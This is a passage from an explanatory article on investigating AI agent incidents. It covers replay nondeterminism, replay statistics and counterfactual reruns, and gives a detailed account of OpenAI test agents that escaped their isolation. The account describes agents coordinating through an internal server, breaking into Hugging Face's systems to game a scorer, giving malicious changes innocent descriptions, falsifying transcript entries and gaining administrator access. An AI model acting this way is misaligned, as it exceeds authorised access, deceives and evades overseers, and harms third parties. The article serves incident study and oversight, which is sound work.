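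Gond and colleagues add that in most of these routines the result depends on the shape of the batch, not on what the other requests contain, so a record of batch shapes would not need to include other customers' text. The record would still be awkward to keep, because requests join and leave while the model is writing, and the batch can change from one token to the next. Hydari and Iqbal mention mixture-of-experts models as a possible exception. These models send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and this routing can interact with the other requests in the batch.

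### One prompt, 80 different texts

To measure the effect, He and colleagues gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. If an investigator picked two of these runs at random, one as the incident and the other as the replay, the texts would match less than 8% of the time.

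All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Texts that diverge like this rarely converge again. When Gond and colleagues reran requests to a smaller model under changing load, the replies often matched the reference for hundreds of tokens, but most differed again almost immediately after the first mismatch.

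Repeated runs with greedy decoding diverge where two tokens are almost equally probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token however small the margin, so the second run continued with "have" instead of "know".

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at a temperature of zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One small reasoning model's replies diverged across these combinations on more than 90% of a set of mathematics problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer rounding. On a harder set, the length of the model's BF16 replies to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. A replay of an incident could therefore contain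 a much longer or shorter reasoning trace than the original, even with the same prompt.

Higher-precision FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues' alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and does the arithmetic in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%. They did not run large-scale tests on models with more than 70 billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for the models behind most commercial agents.

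Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured variation in token probabilities rather than in the finished text. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside other prompts, using four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and four types of GPU, and compared the probabilities up to the first point where the texts differed. Among the ten most likely tokens at each position, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points.

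The large variations occurred at probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the formula that turns scores into probabilities is most sensitive in the middle. At a temperature of 1, a small change $\Delta z$ in a token's score changes its probability $p$ by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z.$$

The multiplier is 0.25 for a token with probability 0.5 and about 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99, so the same rounding error has about 25 times as much effect on the first token as on the second.

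Rounding errors also matter when the agent samples. The refund agent looks up the order if the random draw falls below 0.637. If rounding lowers that boundary to 0.636, the agent escalates the case on a draw of 0.6365 instead, even with the same seed. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run could indicate how sensitive that run is to such errors. An investigator whose logs include token probabilities could look for close choices just before the harmful action.

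Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. The studies used different hardware and methods, so both results may be right, but an investigator can't assume that a replay on a quiet server will be closer to the original.

### The cost of identical text

He and colleagues rewrote the GPU routines so that each sum always runs in the same order, and all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the new routines. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software.

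SGLang and vLLM, another open-source serving program, have since adopted this approach. Gond and colleagues found that it reduced SGLang's throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, by 24% to 36%. The loss can be worse when only some customers want repeatable text, because every request in the batch has to use the slower routines. When one of 11 requests needed repeatable output, generation fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

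Their own system, LLM-42, checks only the requests that ask for it:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the normal, fast way.
2. It recomputes them in a pass of fixed size, so the additions follow the same order on every run.
3. If the two versions agree, it releases the tokens to the user.
4. If they differ, it keeps the tokens up to the last match, adds the next token from the recomputed version and continues from there.

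In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second. When every request needed repeatable output, it regenerated at most 11% of the tokens in any test workload. With this overhead, a company running its own model could plausibly make an agent's calls repeatable without doing the same for the rest of its traffic.

The company would have to turn on deterministic mode before the incident. If the original run was in normal mode, a deterministic replay will produce the same text every time, but that text may differ from what the agent originally wrote. The Feynman experiment shows how this could happen, since the normal servers produced 80 different texts and the modified ones produced only one.

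Customers of hosted services get weaker assurances. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has offered a seed setting and a `system_fingerprint` field that helps track changes in its systems, but promised only "mostly consistent" output. An investigator could tell from a changed fingerprint that the replay ran on a different setup, but the batches could differ even if the fingerprint stayed the same. In July 2026, Hydari and Iqbal still described determinism on commercial services with seed settings as best-effort. In January, Gond and colleagues found that operators were mostly using deterministic inference for debugging and verification, not for ordinary customers.

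### From one reply to a whole trajectory

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems, with ten attempts per problem in each configuration. Runs of the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and led to different solutions.

One agent was estimated to solve 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. On more than a third of the problems, the agent would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so an investigator who replayed one of its failures and saw it succeed would have learned very little.

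Setting the temperature to zero did not make success rates more stable, either for models on the researchers' own servers or for one they accessed through Mistral's hosted service. One agent solved 31.4% of the problems at a temperature of 1 but 20.4% at zero, so replaying its run at zero would have tested a noticeably less capable agent than the one that originally ran.

Small differences at each step add up quickly. Suppose that, as long as everything has matched so far, the next step of a replay matches the original with probability 0.99. The chance that all 200 steps of a run match is

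$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

If each step of a replay has a 0.99 probability of matching the original run, half of the replays will have diverged by step 69. That probability may be optimistic if a match means identical text. A 300-token step would match that often only if the chance of a mismatch were about 1 in 30,000 per token.

Investigators rarely need the whole trajectory to recur, though. They want to know whether the agent would delete the folder again, which it could do in several ways. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) shows that how consistent a set of runs appears depends on whether one compares the final decisions, the sets of tools or the sequence of tool calls. If the refund agent looks up the order and then the policy in one run, reverses those steps in another, and pays in both, the runs match on the decision and the tools but not on the sequence. Investigators who report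 that a replay "matched" should specify what they compared.

Reproducing a rare action takes many runs. If an action has probability $p$ in each run, it appears at least once in $n$ independent runs with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For an action with a 1% chance, the investigator needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The same formula shows how little a failed replay rules out. If the action never recurs in $n$ runs, the highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

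$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a recurrence | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The first row applies to Yun and colleagues' two unchanged reruns of the simulated bank. An agent that destroys data in 9% of runs could still produce thirty clean runs, and a company with 1,000 such runs a day would have about 90 incidents daily.

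Comparing two versions of an agent also takes many runs if the difference is small. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement across their 500 problems takes about 9 runs of the whole set. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

Replays may also all be clean because the investigator rebuilt the context wrongly. Suppose an agent deletes the folder in 5% of runs when a certain memory note is present and never otherwise. Thirty replays with the note would all be clean about 21% of the time, while thirty without it would always be clean. A clean set is therefore nearly five times as likely if the note is missing, so the investigator should check the context before calling the original deletion a fluke.

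### Playing back and generating again

People use "replay" for several procedures that answer different questions.

| Procedure | Model outputs | Tool results | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | Recorded | Recorded | What happened, and in what order |
| Regeneration with recorded tool results | New | Recorded | Whether the saved inputs are enough to produce the action |
| Regeneration with live tools | New | New | What the agent does under present conditions |

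*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system for replaying an agent's run. For each model call, the system hashes the entire request, including the messages, model name and tool definitions, and stores the response under that hash. During playback, the harness runs again, and whenever it produces a request with a known hash, the system returns the stored response instead of calling the model. The system stores and returns tool results in the same way, using a hash of the arguments.

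Playback is completely repeatable, so it is a good way to follow an incident step by step. It can also test a reconstruction, because if an examiner gets one word of a memory file wrong when rebuilding the context, the request will have a different hash and the system will find no stored response. A match is therefore strong evidence that the examiner has the right text. But since the model never runs during playback, a match doesn't show what the model would do if it received that text again.

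One of the system's sample log entries is labelled `deterministic: true` and has a temperature of zero. The repeatability here comes from the stored response, so the label does not mean that the provider's model would give the same answer again.

Regeneration runs the model, and it works best one step at a time. If a new run diverges at step 3, it may call a tool with arguments that the original run never used, so there is no recorded result to return. Starting each step from its recorded context avoids this problem. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that reports an action-match rate for its replays instead of assuming that they are exact. In a 200-step run with a 0.99 chance of a match at each step, about 198 steps would match when tested separately, but a continuous replay would match all 200 only 13% of the time.

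Live tools make the test less controlled. In the Harbour case the folder no longer exists, so an agent with access to the real mail server would face a different situation from Monday's and might do more damage. The examiner needs a copy of the mailbox or a simulated server that returns Monday's results.

### When one operator controls everything

These problems are arguably all solvable. Rounding and the random generator both follow fixed rules, and anyone who controls the model, the software and the hardware can hold both constant. Shah found that runs of a local model replay exactly, without special routines, when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. In Hydari and Iqbal's demonstration for an ordinary processor, two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small older model, sample the same tokens from the same seed.

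Similar evidence comes from training, which involves far more computation than a single reply. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) cites Chen and colleagues, who exactly reproduced the training of seven deep-learning models by recording and replaying the sources of randomness. It also cites the US Software Engineering Institute's view that people often exaggerate how unrepeatable machine learning is.

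A company that runs its own model can replay a run exactly if it prepares in advance. It would have to keep the model, the full input to each call, the tool results, the exact software versions and the same type of hardware. Hatta notes that repeatability on one platform and software release does not generally extend to another, so a company that replaces its GPUs may lose the ability to replay last year's incidents. A provider could also offer exact replay to customers who paid for the slower service, since it controls its own servers. An outside investigator with a copy of the user's disk can't do any of this alone.

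Joshi and colleagues argue that developers should aim for stable response frequencies instead of bit-exact output, which hides a model's rare and dangerous responses because these appear only when someone samples many times. Investigators can use both. Exact replay can confirm that the saved inputs suffice to reproduce what the agent did, and stable frequencies make a set of 299 reruns informative about the original agent.

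An exact replay does not show how likely the action was. If the refund agent, sampling at a temperature of 1, refused a customer because the random draw was 0.99, replaying the run with that draw will produce a refusal every time, even though the agent refuses only about 2% of such requests. To estimate that rate, the investigator has to rerun the same context with many different seeds.

As with the refund agent's escalation, an exact replay also doesn't show which input mattered. If the agent deleted the Harbour folder again in an exact replay of Monday's full context, the rule, the note and the page would all still be possible causes. To learn whether the page made a difference, the examiner would have to run the agent without it.

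## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: an investigation with full reasoning traces

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to break in and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions through Artifactory, a server they could install software from, and turned part of it into a message board. On July 10 an agent found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had exposed online. Between July 11 and 13 agents broke into the company's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to its own agents, and OpenAI announced their involvement on July 21.

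Outsiders soon wanted to know why the agents had done it, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) included the question "How did it rationalize its behavior?" OpenAI had the agents' raw reasoning traces and let three outside researchers read them: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had far better evidence than most investigators will get, but they still could not settle several important questions (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

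### Two records that check each other

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigation had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files. Most of the entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. The other source was about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces, many of them several million tokens long.

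The message board and the transcripts can be checked against each other. A message on the board should also appear as an action in its author's transcript, and the transcripts of the agents that read it show what they did next. If many messages could not be matched to an author's transcript, the investigators would know that transcripts were missing.

### How the sample changed the findings

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could say |
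|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Who wrote and read most messages, and how the large group projects developed |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as references to Hugging Face's web domain or to the vulnerabilities the agents used. This is a sensible way to find attackers, but it gives a poor picture of what the whole group was doing, because it could miss an agent that organised other work or one that read the board and stayed out of the attack. The sample also can't be used to calculate what share of agents joined an attack, because OpenAI selected the transcripts for signs of joining one.

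On the second visit, the investigators measured how much they were missing. They drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and were able to match three of those 15 to an author in their transcripts. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and matched six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, matched 25% of them, and estimated the true coverage at roughly 30%.

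Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for three out of 15 runs from about 4% to 48%. But sampling error cannot explain the difference between three and six, because both searches covered the same messages and transcripts. The first search missed half of the authors that the second one found.

For the third visit, OpenAI selected all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that contained the message board's address. The investigators sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that posted them, and six more to an agent in the collection but not to a specific action. They concluded that agents in the collection had written well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

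The investigators could now calculate the participation rate. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

The word PHASEONE kept appearing in messages and reasoning traces, and the investigators at first took it for a stage of some group project. From the fuller collection, they also learned that it was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. They had read the agents' exact words from the start, but they needed the surrounding transcripts to understand them.

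The investigators learned only on their last visit that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case they found was a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

### Missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct these timestamps, so the investigators estimated them.

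Agents sometimes checked the clock or received a web response that included the time, and these moments served as fixed points. If an agent saw the time $t_a$ at entry $a$ of its transcript and $t_b$ at entry $b$, the estimate for an entry $k$ between them was

$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a).$$

For example, if an agent saw 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:30 at entry 260, entry 220 would get the time 14:10. The method assumes that every entry took equally long, so one slow command can distort the estimated times around it.

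To test the method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from the others. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the test provides little evidence about long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were fixed points, whose times were accurate to within seconds. The other ten fell between fixed points, and their estimated times were accurate to within a few minutes.

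This is good enough for the main sequence of events. The investigators put the first data extraction from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 UTC on July 11 and the first command run there at around 16:00. OpenAI's technical report gives 04:38 and 16:07.

The evidence does not always show which agent had an idea first, and therefore which agents copied it. In one case, three agents seemed to have found a technique before the agent whose version spread widely. The three may have publicised it badly, or the estimated times may be wrong.

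### Resets and lost activity

Each agent ran its commands in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers, and containers sometimes reset. A reset wiped the most recent part of the agent's transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent later found some of its own messages there and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. The investigators estimate that resets erased the record of 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

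A reset removes a passage from both the transcript and the agent's memory. The transcript is then an incomplete record of what the agent did, but it is still a fair guide to the model's later context. After compaction or pruning in OpenClaw, the transcript can be a better record of the agent's actions than of the model's context, because it can keep text that the model no longer receives.

Other transcripts ended too soon. One agent's message reached the board two hours after its transcript stopped, for instance.

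The copy of the board did not capture all of the agents' communication either, because they also exchanged files and messages in other places. The investigators believe that these carried only a small minority of the communication. OpenAI made the copy on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran the board. An agent could have used that access to edit or delete messages. The investigators found earlier attempts to do so, but none that succeeded. They thought later tampering was unlikely, but they had no transcripts from July 19 to check.

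### The stop on July 12

Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. All eleven agents that the analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that day, and nobody has explained why the agents stopped.

The investigators think that an outside process shut the agents down. If the cause had instead been many agents running out of budget together, one might expect some of them to have discussed this in advance, and the investigators saw no such discussion. But one investigator confirmed in a reply on the forum LessWrong that they had not examined the ends of the transcripts. OpenAI ran the servers and would be best placed to find the cause, but its chronology has no entry for when the agents stopped.

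Someone with only the message counts could easily mistake the drop in activity that followed for the agents losing interest or deciding to stop attacking. Because of the sudden end, it is also unknown what the agents would have done next, including whether they would have submitted answers obtained by cheating.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the internal model, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore also couldn't test an explanation by rerunning the agents that ran on it with part of the input changed.

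### AI analysts and their mistakes

Three people could not have read all the transcripts. If the average length was two million tokens, the 1,300 transcripts would contain about two billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them.

The investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model searched the whole collection twelve times for particular kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then followed up on the results and wrote summaries. Together they produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked as much as they could by hand.

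Wijk and colleagues report several mistakes. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which three to six were real.

Some results also depended heavily on how the analyst interpreted the question. Under a narrow reading, at least 20% of agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Either figure could be correct for its own definition.

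The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The first analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

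The second analyst had the evidence it needed, unlike the models in the simulated bank, but its opinion was still worse than the first analyst's. An analyst with this bias is particularly unreliable when judging an agent's motive, because it may accept the agent's excuse as a justification.

A less likely but more serious danger was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, had deliberately misled the investigators. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have detected one. Readers on LessWrong asked whether the investigators could have used another company's model, which would at least have removed this conflict of interest.

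The investigators believe that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they also say they could not have done the work in six days without AI. It makes sense for anyone relying on their report to give more weight to findings that someone could check mechanically, such as who wrote a message, than to an analyst's summary of an agent's intentions.

### What the agents did, and why

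The findings about what the agents did are well supported. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Individual classifications may be wrong, but the messages, the transcripts and the events at Hugging Face are consistent with one another. Hugging Face's own records support the link to OpenAI. They contained the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files.

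The reasoning traces were most useful for working out the agents' motive. The agents downloaded private benchmark data from Hugging Face, so an investigator with only the server logs would probably conclude that they wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked.

Many agents had impossible tasks, in which the specified vulnerability could not lead to the flag. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They began looking for ways to fool this check and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

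The check did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Much of the attack was therefore based on their false belief that the check existed. Server logs could not have revealed that belief, but the agents discussed it at length in their traces and on the board.

The AI analysts classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

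| Reason found in the trace | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or transcripts from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The average agent had nearly four of these reasons. When asked to pick the main one, the analysts chose the scorer for about 60% of agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely. They also note that the two motives overlap, since an agent might want another agent's transcript either to copy the solution or to learn how the scorer had treated it.

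A better argument for the scorer is that the agents already had a way to produce the flags but kept searching for several days, so they were probably looking for something else. This argument does not depend on the analysts' classifications or on taking the agents' stated reasons at face value.

The investigators are also confident that agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same problem but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. They checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question, but the explicit statements leave little doubt that the agents that made them knew they were exceeding their task.

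Findings based on what the agents did not write are weaker, because a model can act on a consideration without writing it down, and the analysts may have missed some passages or interpreted them too charitably. The sweeps found very little reasoning about avoiding detection by humans, though agents often discussed getting past automated security checks. In a few cases, agents had given malicious changes innocent descriptions, which suggests they were trying to mislead people even where no such intent appeared in their reasoning.

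The traces also left some of the agents' beliefs unexplained. Certain agents thought that Hugging Face might host the programs they had to attack, and the investigators could not work out where they got this idea. The investigators also do not know why agents worried that the scorer would read their actions but seemed unconcerned that it might read their reasoning. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their traces, so the agents may have learned that nobody grades their reasoning, or they may have inferred this from the ExploitGym paper.

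It is also unclear why the agents helped one another so readily. Some risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the group, and one described such help as "altruistic". An OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that the agents might have helped because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain settings. A model trained to cooperate might well call its help altruistic, so the agent's choice of word does little to show which explanation is right.

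### The dispute over access

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later.

METR had recently set out what it thought such investigations should cover, as The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreed questions left out three topics from METR's list: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It was reasonable to ask about a broader pattern because in May, according to The Decoder, METR had studied models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

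Critics raised these omissions in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One complained that the investigation's date range excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI, in which they gained administrator access to a research cluster on July 19. The same critic objected to the lack of access to the main model and to the use of an AI analyst that had been involved in the attack.

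Another reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove text and refuse to invite the investigators back. The reader praised the investigators' work but blamed OpenAI for the terms, and wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

OpenAI had the right to remove any information that was not already public. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages from the raw traces, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details about how the main model was trained and how often containers reset.

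Wijk and colleagues reply that, apart from the removals they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and stress that OpenAI answered their questions, supplied more data and invited them back twice.

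This is a fairly convincing defence of the investigators' published findings. The tracing test is particularly helpful because it did not require them to trust OpenAI's selection of transcripts. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts of many agents that used the board, the investigators would have failed to trace many messages to the agents that wrote them, but they failed for only one in 100. The test does assume that the copy of the board was complete.

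The reply doesn't answer the objection to the scope. The investigators could have answered all seven questions correctly without examining how OpenAI's training produced the behaviour or whether its staff should have stopped the agents sooner.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published their reports on August 26. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of OpenAI's report as 37 pages and the investigators' as 91. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. It covers a longer period than theirs and uses training data they never had.

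OpenAI traces the message boards back to May, when an agent in a training run left a note on Artifactory asking for a missing file. Its researchers then examined the main model's training and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them for shortcuts. Some of these attempts succeeded and earned a reward, which encouraged the model to try again. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more serious during training. OpenAI thinks the communication developed from training in which agents had a legitimate tool for working together.

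This is a plausible account of how the model acquired its habits, and it supports the researcher who had suggested that training explained the cooperation. But a trend during training does not prove that it caused the attack, and no outsider has been able to examine the data.

OpenAI also found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The ratio of the two discussion rates is

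$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47,$$

so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other. The investigators likewise thought that impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating. They cite an estimate from ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, which is higher than OpenAI's 22%. The reason may be that OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so a model could "solve" an impossible task by some other route.

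The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were trying to find solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues put more emphasis on the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, is closer to Wijk and colleagues' view. It says that worry about the scorer led many agents to keep attacking Hugging Face after they had found the correct flag.

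OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if OpenAI's monitors use a different record, but neither report says that they do. OpenAI could resolve this by comparing the altered entries with what its monitors received.

Accounts of the incident differ even on a simple count. The investigators write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on July 10, while OpenAI's chronology lists 14 at 09:41. Both seem to describe the same discovery, so one may cover only part of it. The difference hardly matters for understanding the agent's motive, but it would matter to Hugging Face when deciding which accounts to secure.

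Where the reports agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the investigations had been independent. OpenAI drew on the outside researchers' work, and both teams used AI models to read OpenAI's transcripts.

OpenAI's report also shows that preventing the incident would have required more than better records. On June 27, its staff linked an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI says its current reasoning-trace monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The June alert suggests that the outcome would also have depended on how the team responded.

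After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. This suggests the test setup contributed much to the behaviour. But OpenAI does not say which model it used, so the result may not apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

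## Rerunning the model with changed inputs to test explanations

In a counterfactual test, the investigator changes one thing in the input, keeps the model and the rest of the input the same, runs the model many times each way and compares how often the behaviour occurs. OpenAI ran a test of this kind when it compared its ExploitGym setup with the harness and instructions from its products. It changed both together, so the hundredfold difference in how often the behaviour occurred doesn't show which of them mattered.

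If the behaviour occurs at a rate $p_1$ when some factor is present and $p_0$ when it is absent, the effect of the factor is

$$\Delta = p_1 - p_0.$$

In the Harbour case, the examiner could restore a copy of the mailbox and run the agent 100 times with the handover page in its context and 100 times without it. If the agent deleted the folder in 90 runs with the page and 10 without, the page clearly makes deletion more likely, regardless of what is in the reasoning trace. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) credits Schneider and Breitinger with the two-part investigative question of whether an AI system caused the event and, if so, what triggered the action. Logs are often enough to answer the first part, but counterfactual tests are the best available way to answer the second because they don't depend on the accuracy of the model's own explanation.

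### Two parameter names

The clearest example comes from CHIVE, the system that Karvonen and colleagues built to find and explain unexpected behaviour. A user had asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script containing this function:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

The call `randomNum(10, 2)` picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. CHIVE's investigator, an AI model, renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` to test its hypothesis that the original names were causing the error. The error then appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

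This is good evidence because the new names leave the arithmetic unchanged. Further edits supported the explanation, because `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. Thirty responses are enough for an effect this large, since the 95% confidence intervals are far apart: about 70% to 95% for the original names and about 1% to 17% for the new ones.

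In another CHIVE case, closer to an agent incident, a model made up a file name for a tool call. Someone reading the log might take this for deception. The system prompt had told the model to respond with "NO other text", and when the investigator removed that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. The operator could fix this by giving the model a way to report problems.

A complete investigation costs only $1 to $2, mostly because the prompts are short. Some changes in output have no meaningful cause, as when a slight rewording of a prompt changes a character's name from Sarah to Anna. Karvonen and colleagues used AI judges to filter out such cases, along with edits that changed several things at once. After an incident, it makes sense to try several wordings of the same edit, as well as an irrelevant edit, to see how much the rate changes without a meaningful cause.

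Three interpretability tools failed to improve predictions in this study: activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations; natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words; and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into labelled features. The result held for two target models, for predictors from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

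Similar tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide a quirk. A hidden quirk can show up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is already in the prompt, so it does not stand out in this way. CHIVE did not let predictors edit the prompt, because that would amount to running the experiment. An investigator who can rerun the model can make such edits and do without the tools. These tools would be most useful where no clean edit can test the explanation, such as when a model may have suspected it was being tested but did not write that down.

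Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict what affects its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained two small models to predict how prompt edits change behaviour, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This is another reason to prefer a rerun to the agent's own explanation.

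### A blocked commit and three explanations

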